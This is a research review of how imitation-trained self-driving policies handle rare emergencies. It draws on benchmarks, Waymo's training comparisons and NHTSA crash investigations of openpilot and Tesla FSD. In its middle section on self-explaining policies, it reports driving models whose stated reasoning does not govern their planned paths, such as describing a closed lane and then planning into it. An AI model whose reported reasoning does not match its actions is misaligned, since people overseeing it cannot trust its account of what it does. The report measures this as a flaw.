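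The newer version had a higher hazard sensitivity than the original, and it hit fewer people while planning to drive further. However, the 95 percent intervals for the two sensitivity scores overlap (−0.01 to 0.14 and 0.05 to 0.16), and the newer version also had lidar. AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 scored no better than the policies trained by imitation alone. Reinforcement learning did not give these policies a strong response to pedestrians in this test.

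### Removing road users inside the planner

A June 2026 audit of another planner is more favorable. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined SparseDrive, an imitation-trained planner that detects other road users and plans a path around them. They removed one detected road user at a time from the planner's internal data and measured how much the path changed. This method leaves no editing traces in the image, but it can't reveal a pedestrian the planner failed to detect.

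Guo and colleagues used physics instead of driving data to decide which road users should matter to the planner. Their formula is based on whether a road user is in or near the car's path, how soon a collision could happen, the type of road user, and the detector's confidence. Across 81 nuScenes frames, removing a relevant road user changed the planner's path by about 4.6 percent on average, roughly 9.5 times the 0.5 percent change from removing an irrelevant one.

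Guo and colleagues also found that the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the path by 4.8 percent on average, as much as a typical relevant one. This compares the largest of roughly 40 values per frame with an average, so some of the similarity is expected. Still, the planner sometimes adjusts the car's path for road users that can't affect it.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *CausalVAD* how causal confusion could lead to this. If other cars in the recordings brake mostly at intersections, for instance, a planner may learn to slow down at intersections and react late to a car that brakes anywhere else. They try to prevent this by retraining the planner, whereas Guo and colleagues audit a planner without retraining it.

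The results of the audit and the pedestrian test are compatible. Guo and colleagues measured how far the path moved, and a path can move a long way without becoming safer. Also, most relevant road users don't require the driver to act suddenly, since even a car ahead at a steady speed counts as relevant.

Tests that remove one thing at a time can also miss a real response. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two objects that each force the car to stop. If either one is removed, the car still stops for the other, so both appear irrelevant. The 787 pedestrian cases mostly avoid this problem because in each one, the plan approached the person's position once the person was removed.

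### Policies that explain themselves

Some driving policies, including AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5, write out their reasoning before producing a path. This is reassuring only if the path depends on the reasoning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that in some designs the text and the path both come from the same visual features, and the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes in real driving scenes. At a green light, for example, a model should recognize that the light is why the car is moving, that a pedestrian at the curb would matter only if they stepped into the road, and that a parked van doesn't matter. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 percent and SimLingo 34.0 percent. Trouble with the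 answer format may partly explain the scores below chance, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if their program couldn't read it.

Models that answered questions better did not plan noticeably better paths (correlation −0.1). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Chembu and colleagues also asked the models for new paths under imagined changes, such as a light turning red. The models' paths were often far from the reference paths, but the changes were described only in the question, and a policy that ignores a sentence about a red light might still stop for a real one.

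Manalu and colleagues changed the stated reason while leaving the images alone. Reversing the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text moved its path 0.64 meters more than a harmless rewording did. Blanking out the cameras moved it 3.28 meters, so the text had some influence, but much less than the images. On the same recordings, AutoVLA's path moved more when they deleted the text (0.67 meters) than when they reversed its meaning (0.26 meters).

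They also checked whether the planned path ended on the side, left or right, given in the model's text. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 cases, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. This measure may understate how well Alpamayo-1.5's path matches its text, which often describes a small nudge around an obstacle. A car that nudges left past a truck and returns to its lane need not end up on the left. AutoVLA's good result doesn't show that its path depends on its text, because both could depend on the navigation instruction it receives.

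Some evidence suggests a closer link between a model's stated reasoning and its path. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor input of the older Alpamayo-R1 and found that its path changed 5.3 times more when its stated reasoning also changed. But a disturbance strong enough to change the reasoning might also change the path directly.

Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a policy had named as its reason. The policy's new text no longer mentioned the object, but its new path did not always match that text. Wagner and colleagues' model failed in a similar way when it correctly described a closed lane but planned to drive into it.

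The test closest to real emergencies uses video from just before recorded crashes. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five small vision-language models to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. They then masked the object that caused the crash, an irrelevant object, or a patch of background. Human volunteers changed their decisions most often when the cause was masked. One typical model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changed its decision in about 46 percent of cases whichever of the three was masked. Such frequent changes when only background is masked show that the model is very unstable, and this instability could hide some real sensitivity to the cause. The models were also general-purpose ones adapted for the experiment, not released driving policies.

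Oh and Lee also trained versions of the models to explain, before making a decision, how the crash could have been avoided. This made them more cautious everywhere. In ordinary videos with no crash, the Qwen model chose to stop or slow down 61 to 69 percent of the time, up from 12 to 25 percent. That change would look like a large improvement on a test made up only of emergencies, even if the model had become no better at recognizing one.

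## Simulated driving sorted by difficulty, and what a reward changes

Researchers have to test a policy on both easy and hard driving to tell whether it has better judgment or is only more cautious in general. Lu, Fu and colleagues did this at Waymo in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), using recordings from San Francisco. Their policies are old, but few studies report failure rates for both ordinary and difficult driving, or compare cloning with other training methods on the same data.

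### Ranking ten-second segments

The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles and were cut into 10-second segments, with 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing. The policies received the positions of other vehicles, the road layout, the traffic lights and the route, rather than camera images. Each policy drove through the test segments in a simulator, while everyone else on the road moved exactly as in the recording. A segment counted as a failure if the car hit anything or left the road.

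The team ranked segments by difficulty using a classifier that estimated how likely one of Waymo's planners was to have a collision or near miss. The classifier was trained on about 86,000 examples labeled by people. The team applied it to a separate set of 4 million segments and selected the hardest 1, 10 and 50 percent.

"Hard" here means hard for an existing planner, which covers more than emergencies. Even the hardest 1 percent is about thirty times larger than the 0.03 percent of miles that Waymo's later search kept as rare.

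### Where the failures were

The table shows how a policy cloned from all the training segments performed. A group's share of failures is its size, as a fraction of the whole, times its failure rate, divided by the overall failure rate. The hardest 1 percent therefore accounts for about 2 percent of failures (0.01 × 9.74 / 4.35).

| Test segments | Failure rate | Approximate share of all failures |
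|---|---|---|
| Hardest 1% | 9.74% | 2% |
| Hardest 10% | 6.72% | 15% |
| Hardest half | 5.14% | 59% |
| All | 4.35% | 100% |

The failure rate rises with difficulty and is 2.2 times the average in the hardest 1 percent. But about 98 percent of the failures happened outside that 1 percent, and about 41 percent happened in the easier half.

These shares are rough because the overall rate comes from a different sample than the other three rates. For several of the study's other policies, the overall rate is higher than the rate in the hardest half, which would mean the easier segments are more dangerous. That may only reflect a difference between the samples.

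Calculating from the ranked sample alone avoids this problem. In every 100 segments, the hardest 50 produce about 2.57 failures and the hardest one about 0.097. So even if the policy never failed in the easier half, the hardest 1 percent of segments would account for less than 4 percent of failures, and the hardest 10 percent for about 26 percent. Emergencies are presumably rarer still, and if they made up 0.03 percent of segments and the policy failed in every one, they would account for only 0.7 percent of its failures.

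Harm could be distributed quite differently from failures, since the study counts a scraped bumper and a high-speed crash as one failure each. For the hardest 1 percent to cause half the harm, a failure there would have to be 25 to 44 times as harmful as the average failure elsewhere. The lower figure assumes that the easier half has no failures. Lu and colleagues didn't measure severity, so we can't tell from their results whether the difference is that large.

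The shares also depend on how badly this policy handled routine driving. It failed in 4.35 percent of 10-second segments, or about once every four minutes, which is far too often for a car on a public road. If engineers made failures outside the hardest 1 percent a hundred times rarer but only halved those within it, the hardest 1 percent would account for just over half of all failures. Failures could thus become concentrated in the hardest segments as a policy improves, because routine driving is easier to fix.

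### Small changes that call for opposite actions

Policies may fail more often in hard segments because the right action can change abruptly there. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, give the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. The turning car can go if the oncoming car is slowing down, but has to wait if the oncoming car is slightly faster. A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so it may produce an action in between, such as creeping into the intersection.

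Cao and colleagues built five near-accident scenarios in simulation. In one, a building hides a car about to cross the road. In another, the car ahead occasionally stops abruptly. The other three involve an oncoming car that cuts into the lane, a left turn with a truck blocking the view, and a merge in which another driver may speed up to close the gap.

The researchers recorded two styles of driving in each scenario, one aggressive and one timid. Hand-written programs supplied the demonstrations for four scenarios, and a human driver supplied them for the merge. The researchers trained one policy by cloning the mixture of both styles. For the other, they cloned each style separately and used reinforcement learning to decide, every few steps, which clone should drive.

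In CARLA, the switching policy collided less often and finished sooner than the clone of the mixture. The switching policy drove timidly where a collision was likely and aggressively elsewhere. In the hidden-car scenario, the clone's trips fell into two groups, one lasting 20 to 22 seconds and the other 25 to 28, and the faster group reached the destination less often. The clone seems to have used a mild version of one style for each trip, without learning when each style was appropriate.

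The mixed clone had little chance to learn to switch styles, because neither demonstrator ever did so. The experiment is therefore better evidence about mixing inconsistent drivers than about whether imitation can learn a sudden change of action. In the two scenarios that Cao and colleagues examined closely in a simpler simulator, the mixed clone had about as many accidents as the switching policy, although the clone drove more slowly.

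### Training with a penalty for collisions

Lu and colleagues compared plain cloning with three other methods. In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in the simulator during training and learns to make its whole drive resemble human driving, but it receives no explicit penalty for collisions. Reinforcement learning alone uses a reward and no human examples. The combined method looks for the policy π that maximizes

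$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid o)\big]$$

The second term is the cloning objective, and λ sets its weight. The first is the total reward from the policy's own driving, with γ slightly reducing the value of later rewards. The reward at each moment is

$$R=\min(c-1,\,0)+\min\big(\max(-1-e,\,-2),\,0\big)$$

where *c* is the gap in meters to the nearest vehicle and *e* is how far the car is past the edge of the road, which is negative while it is on the road. A car that passes 0.4 meters from another vehicle, well inside its lane, gets −0.6. Unlike a symmetric imitation loss, this reward treats an error toward another car differently from an error away from it. It doesn't reward progress or obeying traffic rules, which the policy has to pick up from the human examples.

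| Method | Training segments | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered relative to the human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | All | 9.74% | 4.35% | 99% |
| Cloning | Hardest 10% | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Cloning | Hardest 1% | 7.66% | 6.85% | 94% |
| Closed-loop imitation | All | 7.28% | 2.48% | 100% |
| Closed-loop imitation | Hardest 10% | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | All | 5.29% | 6.66% | 78% |
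| Reinforcement learning | Hardest 10% | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combined | All | 3.72% | 3.35% | 95% |
| Combined | Hardest 10% | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |
| Combined | Hardest 1% | 3.61% | 3.38% | 75% |

The missing penalty was only part of the problem. Cloning from the hardest 10 percent of segments instead of all of them cut failures in the hardest 1 percent by about 40 percent, even though the policy had only a sixteenth as many segments to learn from. This suggests that the large share of easy driving in the training data had kept the policy from learning the hard cases well. Letting the policy practice in the simulator also helped, even without a penalty. With this closed-loop imitation on hard segments, the policy failed 4.21 percent of the time in the hardest 1 percent, slightly less than the original clone's 4.35 percent across all driving.

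The combined method reduced the failure rate in the hardest 1 percent by a further 38 percent, to 2.59 percent. Unlike the clones, this policy did no worse there than it did overall. So the penalty seems to help most in hard driving, as Lu and colleagues argue.

A policy cloned from only the hardest 1 percent of the training data failed more often overall than one cloned from all the data. In the hardest 1 percent of segments, it did better than the clone of all the data but worse than the clone of the hardest 10 percent. Its 40,000 training segments probably included too little ordinary driving for it to learn the basics. The combined method did much better with the same small set, since it could also learn from its own collisions in the simulator, but it covered only 75 percent of the human's distance.

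Slow driving accounts for some of these results. Reinforcement learning alone failed less often in the hardest 1 percent than overall, but it covered only 78 percent of the human's distance, and a slower car may avoid some conflicts. Slowing down can also cause failures in easy traffic, because the replayed vehicles don't react. In one example, the policy slowed in an intersection and a car hit it from behind. The combined policy was also slower than the clones, but adding a small reward for progress made it drive farther with little loss of safety.

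Lu and colleagues also examined 40 failures from hard segments for each of two methods. In 15 of the combined method's failures, a replayed road user ran into the policy's car after it had departed from the recorded drive, compared with 6 for closed-loop imitation. Closed-loop imitation more often clipped objects in passing (16 failures against 8) or left the road (8 against 2), errors that the reward penalizes. Because replayed road users don't react to the policy's car, the combined policy's advantage in traffic that does react may be larger than its failure rate suggests.

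### Work zones and pedestrians in CARLA

More recent policies can also score well on a standard test but do badly when the hazards change. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) added 100 scenarios to Bench2Drive and ran two published policies, SimLingo and LEAD, on them without retraining. SimLingo uses only cameras, while LEAD also uses lidar and radar. The driving score reflects how much of the route a policy completes, with deductions for infractions. LEAD's score fell from 94.70 on the original test to 39.95 on the new scenarios, and SimLingo's fell from 85.07 to 41.00.

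These are common hazards. Three quarters of the scenarios are work zones, where barrels and cones mark a detour or a narrowed lane. The rest involve people who step into the road or come out from behind a bus, a construction vehicle or a building. The policies had trained in the CARLA towns used for these scenarios, so unfamiliar streets don't explain the drop.

| Hazard | Scenarios | LEAD score | LEAD collisions | SimLingo score | SimLingo collisions |
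|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 39.11 | 36% | 33.29 | 45% |
| Pedestrians crossing unexpectedly | 10 | 40.64 | 70% | 55.76 | 50% |
| Pedestrians and others hidden from view | 15 | 43.66 | 60% | 69.71 | 40% |

LEAD collided more often in scenarios with sudden hazards than in work zones, but SimLingo did not. LEAD collided in 16 of the 25 scenarios with pedestrians or hidden road users (64 percent) and in 27 of the 75 work zones (36 percent). SimLingo collided in about 45 percent of each, and its driving score was almost twice as high for the sudden hazards. SimLingo, at least, had more difficulty with unusual road layouts, even though it had time to respond to them.

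The policies also made some basic errors in good conditions. LEAD ran a red light on three routes and SimLingo on six, and seven of those nine were in clear daylight.

In one stormy night scenario, a child runs across the road. The child is visible to LEAD's camera for 1.2 seconds before impact. LEAD brakes, speeds up again and hits the child at 20.7 kilometers per hour. SimLingo has the child in view for only 0.65 seconds and hits the child at 35.9 kilometers per hour. Stopping from that speed would take about 1.2 seconds even if the car braked at 8 meters per second squared with no delay, so SimLingo could hardly have avoided a collision by braking alone once the child appeared. Its main mistake may have been approaching so fast in the dark.

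It isn't clear how much of this is due to imitation. In CARLA the demonstrator is a program, and *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) describes LEAD as an attempt to limit the unrealistic information that such programs have. Sahu and colleagues don't report how the demonstrator would handle the new scenarios. If it has no rule for following a lane marked by barrels, a policy that copies it perfectly would fail there too.

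They also propose a stricter safety score, on which LEAD gets 11.85 and SimLingo 15.27. These scores are low mostly because the driving is jerky. With only the added safety deductions, such as one for not slowing before a collision, the scores are 36.88 and 37.58. The rest of the drop comes from multiplying by a measure of smoothness, which penalizes sudden acceleration and braking and so could also penalize a necessary emergency stop.

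### Teachers that did not copy human driving

The reinforcement-learning teacher in *DriveZero*, a system from the carmaker Xiaomi, started from random weights and trained in simulated traffic built from nuPlan recordings. Its reward includes penalties for serious events such as collisions, a bonus for reaching the goal, and the product of six scores for safety, rule-following and comfort. Because the six scores are multiplied, high scores can't make up for a very low one, as they could in an average.

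Human driving still shapes the practice, because the recordings supply the starting scenes and the teacher's goals are places the human driver later reached. The self-play teacher in *TerraTransfer* (2026) instead uses only maps, with no recorded traffic or goals.

nuPlan has test sets of random and hard scenes, which makes it possible to compare how far different drivers' scores fall. In the table, other road users move as they did in the recording. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner are trained on human driving.

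| Driver | Random scenes | Hard scenes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded human drive, replayed | 94.03 | 85.96 | 8.07 |
| PlanTF | 85.62 | 69.70 | 15.92 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.19 | 75.99 | 13.20 |
| *DriveZero*'s teacher | 94.50 | 89.97 | 4.53 |

The human drive also scores about 8 points lower on the hard scenes, so a planner that copied the human perfectly would still show at least half of each imitation planner's drop. The remaining 5 to 8 points better indicate how much imitation adds to the drop. The teacher's score drops less than the human's, but the teacher was trained in simulations built from the same collection of recordings, with a reward that resembles the test score.

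The teacher needs exact information about the road and traffic, which a car with only cameras doesn't have. *DriveZero* therefore trains a camera-based student to copy the teacher's planned paths on recorded frames. This is still imitation, and replacing the human demonstrator with the teacher didn't help by itself. On the standard NAVSIM test, a student that copied human paths scored 93.92, and one that copied the teacher's paths scored 93.61. The score rose to 94.41 only when the student also copied the teacher's paths to other goals from the same scene, which a human recording can't provide.

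A larger version of *DriveZero*, trained on 237,000 additional simulated scenes, scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for the human driver. It scored higher than the human on progress (92.5 versus 87.5) but slightly lower on the collision component of safety (99.2 versus 100).

### Practice against other copies of the policy

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) train a camera-based student with DAgger instead of on recorded frames alone. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning, rather than a person, supplies the actions for the student to imitate. Copies of the student control all the vehicles in a simplified simulator, so its mistakes create unusual traffic for the other copies to handle. The researchers then adapt the student to real camera images.

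In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings, other road users behave more aggressively at each level of difficulty. The cloned policy scored 45.2 out of 100 on easy scenes and 4.9 on extreme ones. Training the same network with DAgger raised these scores to 61.8 and 24.3 when the student controlled a single car, and to 65.8 and 24.6 with self-play. The proportional gain was much larger on extreme scenes, which suggests that a clone's lack of practice with its own mistakes hurts it most when traffic is dangerous.

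The results for DrivoR, a stronger planner, don't fit that pattern.

| Training of the camera-based planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR, copying human paths | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 |
| DrivoR, self-play with a teacher | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| *DriveZero* | 78.5 | 47.2 | 16.0 | 28.7 |
| *DriveZero* with extra simulated scenes | 81.9 | 60.5 | 24.7 | 27.6 |

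The planner that copied humans did best on extreme scenes. Rowe and colleagues looked at its drives and found that it tended to go fast, which let it outrun vehicles that were trying to hit it. The self-play planner gave way to them and often got stuck, which also lowers the score.

When the planners collided, the human-copying version was moving at 5.27 meters per second on average, compared with 1.95 for the self-play version. A car carries about seven times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed, so a ranking by expected injury could differ from the ranking by score. The averages combine all difficulty levels, so they don't show whether collisions are more severe in extreme scenes.

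*DriveZero* also does much worse as difficulty rises. Without the extra scenes, it scored lower on hard scenes than the DrivoR planner that copied human paths. Training without human demonstrations has raised average scores, but the resulting policies still do far worse in dangerous traffic than in easy traffic.

### Learning from unsafe alternatives

*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* describes NegWAM, a method that supplies the unsafe alternatives missing from ordinary recordings. For each training sample, it searches a library of 16,000 paths for ones that stay within a meter of the human driver's path on average but score zero in NAVSIM, for example because they hit something or leave the road. It finds at least one such path for 86 percent of samples.

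Training then pushes the policy's plan away from these paths. If *a* is the average distance between an unsafe path and the human's, and *d* is the distance between the unsafe path and the policy's plan, the added loss is

$$\max(0.9\,a-d,\;0)$$

Suppose the unsafe path is 0.8 meters from the human's path. A plan 0.3 meters from the unsafe path gets a penalty of 0.42, while a plan that matches the human's path gets none. The policy also learns to rank the human's path above the unsafe ones for the current scene.

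The method was meant to make dangerous situations safer. On NAVSIM's hard test set, it raised the score from 37.7 to 40.4. More training without unsafe paths raised it only to 38.2, so most of the gain came from adding those paths. In HUGSIM, a simulator unfamiliar to the policy, the score rose from 64.0 to 81.7 on easy scenes, where traffic was mild. It fell slightly at the other three difficulty levels, including from 12.6 to 10.8 on extreme scenes.

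The gain on NAVSIM's hard set didn't come from avoiding collisions either. In the original scenes, the score for staying on the road rose from 88.7 to 94.4, but the collision score fell from 96.8 to 96.6. In the follow-up scenes, which start the car from altered positions, the collision score fell from 79.5 to 79.2.

Sural and Rajkumar's DriveSafer shows a similar pattern. It adds penalties to DiffusionDrive's training for leaving the road and coming too close to other road users. While driving, it also compares slightly altered versions of its plan and picks the safest. Together, these changes reduced the number of NAVSIM scenes with a score of zero from 653 to 340 out of 12,146. Cases of leaving the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, but the collision score improved only from 98.2 to 98.3. A map is enough to check whether a path leaves the road, but avoiding a collision also requires predicting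 well what other people will do.

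## What crash records of cars on the road show

Road records can show how often emergencies actually happen and how much harm they do, which simulators can't. But serious crashes are so rare per mile that most fleets have too few of them to support firm conclusions.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers (reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). They took the human rate to be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

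The derivation treats each mile as an independent trial with a chance *r* of a death. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then (1 − *r*)^*n*. To rule out a true rate of *r* or worse at 95 percent confidence, *n* has to be so large that a car with that rate would get through it without a death at most 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3.0}{r} = \frac{3.0}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

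A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles. If one person died during the test, the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

The website Driverless Future objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. It cites 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths in the same year. That correction raises the required distance by about 9 percent, to 300 million miles. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the car stays the same, while developers replace their driving software every few months.

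A death rate per mile is also a poor measure of how well a car handles emergencies, because a car that rarely got into them could have a low rate even if it handled them badly.

### Five crashes with openpilot

Comma.ai sells a device that mounts on the windshield of an ordinary car and controls the steering and, on some models, the speed. The driver must supervise it. Its software, openpilot, is a useful case because the code is public and comma.ai describes how it trains the driving model.

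On September 21, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating about 30,000 of these devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the agency's summary. In each of the five crashes, a car with the device hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and four of the five injured 11 others. The agency's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles."

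*第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, matches one fatal crash, in Louisiana in February 2026, to a police account. A Toyota RAV4 hit an empty, marked police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with an earlier accident. Two passengers in the Toyota's back seat died. If the match is right, the other fatal crash killed one person, but the public data don't identify that crash.

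A crash into a stopped police car with flashing lights may not have begun as an emergency. At 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour), a driver who noticed the lights from 300 meters away would have had 10 seconds to slow down or change lanes. If the road was straight and clear, the first error was not slowing for a visible obstacle, and the emergency came later because nobody had braked. The crash could count as a failure of routine driving if it is classified by the situation just before that first error.

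The five crashes don't show whether openpilot is more dangerous than an ordinary driver. kvynlim reports in *comma.ai openpilot* that its users have driven over 300 million miles in total. Two fatal crashes in 300 million miles would be 0.67 per 100 million miles, with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 2.4. The rate for human drivers is about 1 per 100 million miles, well inside that interval. The mileage may also include driving without openpilot, and NHTSA may not know of every crash.

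### How comma.ai trained the driving model

The release notes for *openpilot 0.10* (2025) describe a change in training. Earlier versions predicted where a human driver would be a few moments later, and a hand-written program worked out how to get the car there. The new version learns the whole maneuver from a world model, a large network that predicts how a driving scene will continue. Together with the notes for *openpilot 0.10.3*, they describe roughly this procedure:

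1. The current policy drives in a simulator that shifts the viewpoint of recorded video, while the training program disturbs the car's motion.
2. The world model, which has access to what happened later in the recording, suggests how to get from the car's present position to where the human driver went.
3. The policy learns to predict those suggestions.

This method is close to DAgger, except that the world model replaces the demonstrator. It is still imitation, because the training target comes from the human's drive and the release notes mention no penalty for collisions.

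The next version, described in *openpilot 0.11*, also replaced the simulator. Its world model learned from about 42,000 hours of video and generates both the images and the suggested actions. Comma.ai says the old simulator could reproduce only small differences from the recorded speed. It would therefore have been hard to simulate a policy approaching a stopped car much too fast, so the policy presumably got little practice correcting that mistake. According to kvynlim, comma.ai released version 0.11 on March 17, 2026, after the Louisiana crash.

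But this policy may not have controlled the braking. In openpilot's default mode, called Chill, the network estimates where the car ahead is, and a conventional program sets the speed. The end-to-end policy controls braking only in Experimental mode. If a car in Chill mode hits a stopped vehicle, the fault may lie in the detection or in the conventional program, neither of which imitates human braking.

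Before version 0.10, comma.ai's filters excluded 78 percent of low-speed frames from the data used to train detection of the car ahead. The company reduced this to 52 percent and reports much better detection of stopped cars, especially at low approach speeds. It also tested the change in 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car. Too few relevant examples may have contributed to crashes of this type, but those examples were for training a network to find cars, which any modular system must also do.

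### Other explanations for the same crashes

At least one of the fatal crashes may have involved a modified version of the software. The Toyota in Louisiana was apparently running FrogPilot, which other developers adapted from openpilot. Nobody can tell whether comma.ai's training contributed to the crash without knowing what those developers changed and which release they started from.

Alternatively, the software may have reacted but been unable to brake hard enough. IT之家 quotes comma.ai's warning that openpilot deliberately limits how sharply it can slow the car. Suppose the limit is 3.5 meters per second squared (an assumed value, typical of cruise control), and the system detects a stationary car 60 meters ahead while traveling at 30 meters per second. Full braking at 8 meters per second squared would stop the car in 56 meters. At the limit, the car would need 129 meters to stop and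 would hit the obstacle at about 22 meters per second. Because of this limit, a policy that had learned exactly when a human would brake could still crash.

*三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界"安卓"的公司被查* (2026), in the Chinese trade magazine 汽车商业评论, notes that on some cars openpilot only steers, while the carmaker's own cruise control does the following and braking. It adds that a device can be switched on without controlling the car. NHTSA counts crashes in which the system was "powered on or engaged," according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths*, so its count may include crashes in which openpilot was not controlling the car. Comma.ai's list of *Supported Cars* has a column showing which system controls the speed.

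Factory-installed cruise control can fail in the same way. Volvo Cars' *Limitations for adaptive cruise control* warns that the system, which uses a camera and radar, does not brake for slow or stationary vehicles.

Finally, the driver should have stepped in, since Comma.ai requires drivers to be ready to take over at any time and its device monitors them with a camera. Lambert notes that NHTSA also quotes the company's advertising of "hands free driving for the car you already have."

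The car's log could help separate these explanations, several of which may be true of the same crash.

| Possible cause | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| The policy copied steady driving | Experimental mode on, the vehicle ahead detected, and a plan to keep going |
| The network missed the vehicle | A low estimated probability of a vehicle ahead until shortly before impact |
| The braking limit was too low | Braking at the limit before impact |
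| Factory cruise control was in charge | No speed commands from openpilot |
| A modification changed the behavior | A different plan when engineers replay the drive through the standard software |
| The driver was not paying attention | Eyes off the road and no use of the pedals or wheel |

The first row describes how the copycat problem would appear on the road. NHTSA plans to analyze data from each crash, but the public descriptions so far are consistent with every row.

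### The same crash in other systems

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also requires a driver to supervise. Its version 12 release notes describe a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips. That sounds like imitation at a very large scale, but the notes don't show how much other training the network received or how later versions differ.

NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare and fog. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The document opening that analysis (NHTSA, 2026) focuses on whether FSD detects poor camera visibility and warns the driver in time. In each crash added since the investigation began, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

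NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that an update meant to fix the problem might have affected only three of the nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling may have led it to under-report similar crashes. Outsiders can check little of this because nearly all of the 55 documents in NHTSA's file were redacted or came with a request for redaction, according to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers.

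If the vehicle ahead wasn't visible to the cameras, a policy that imitated human drivers better might still have crashed using the same cameras. A policy could learn to slow down when visibility is poor, as careful drivers do, but the public documents don't show whether FSD's training data included many examples of this.

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns traffic violations with FSD engaged, such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles and lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Red lights are part of routine driving, so the failures in Tesla's record are not limited to emergencies.

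A collision with a slow or stationary vehicle ahead is the type of crash that recurs most clearly across companies. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (2026), examined two fatal crashes from 2024 in which Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, failed to stop for stationary vehicles. In one, a Ford hit a Honda standing in the center lane of a highway in San Antonio and killed the Honda's driver. Claims Journal (2025) reports that Rivian recalled 24,214 vehicles after its hands-free system misclassified a slow vehicle.

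These systems differ in their sensors and software, and Volvo's warning concerns ordinary cruise control. Cars without an imitation-trained policy have the same weakness, so when a car with such a policy hits a stationary vehicle, the crash is only weak evidence against imitation. The policy could have trouble learning the right response by imitation, but stationary vehicles are also hard to detect from far away at high speed, whatever system controls the brakes.

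### How human supervisors change the record

Crash records leave out the errors that a supervising driver corrects in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy makes 1,000 dangerous errors in routine driving and 10 in emergencies. The driver usually has several seconds to correct a routine error and catches 999 of them. Emergencies leave much less time, and the driver catches only 5 of those errors. The record then contains one routine crash and five emergency crashes, so emergencies account for 83 percent of the crashes but only 1 percent of the policy's errors.

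This could make a policy's errors look concentrated in emergencies even if they weren't. It also means a low crash rate may depend heavily on the driver. Without the driver, the 1,004 errors the driver caught would also become dangerous, and all but five of them happened in routine driving.

The filter works less well when drivers trust the system too much. The NTSB concluded that overreliance on BlueCruise contributed to both fatal crashes, and its full report also cites alcohol-impaired driving and the limits of the car's driver monitoring. Even drivers with their hands on the wheel may not react in time. CNN's *NHTSA releases Tesla Autopilot data as scrutiny mounts* describes an earlier investigation of Teslas that hit emergency vehicles while using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system. Drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second before impact in 37 of the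 43 crashes with detailed logs.

Some crashes enter the record late or not at all. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when NTSB investigators called. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes, but the number of reports doesn't give a crash rate. Espeland (2026), who analyzes these reports for the agency, states in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* that "no safety claims are being made."

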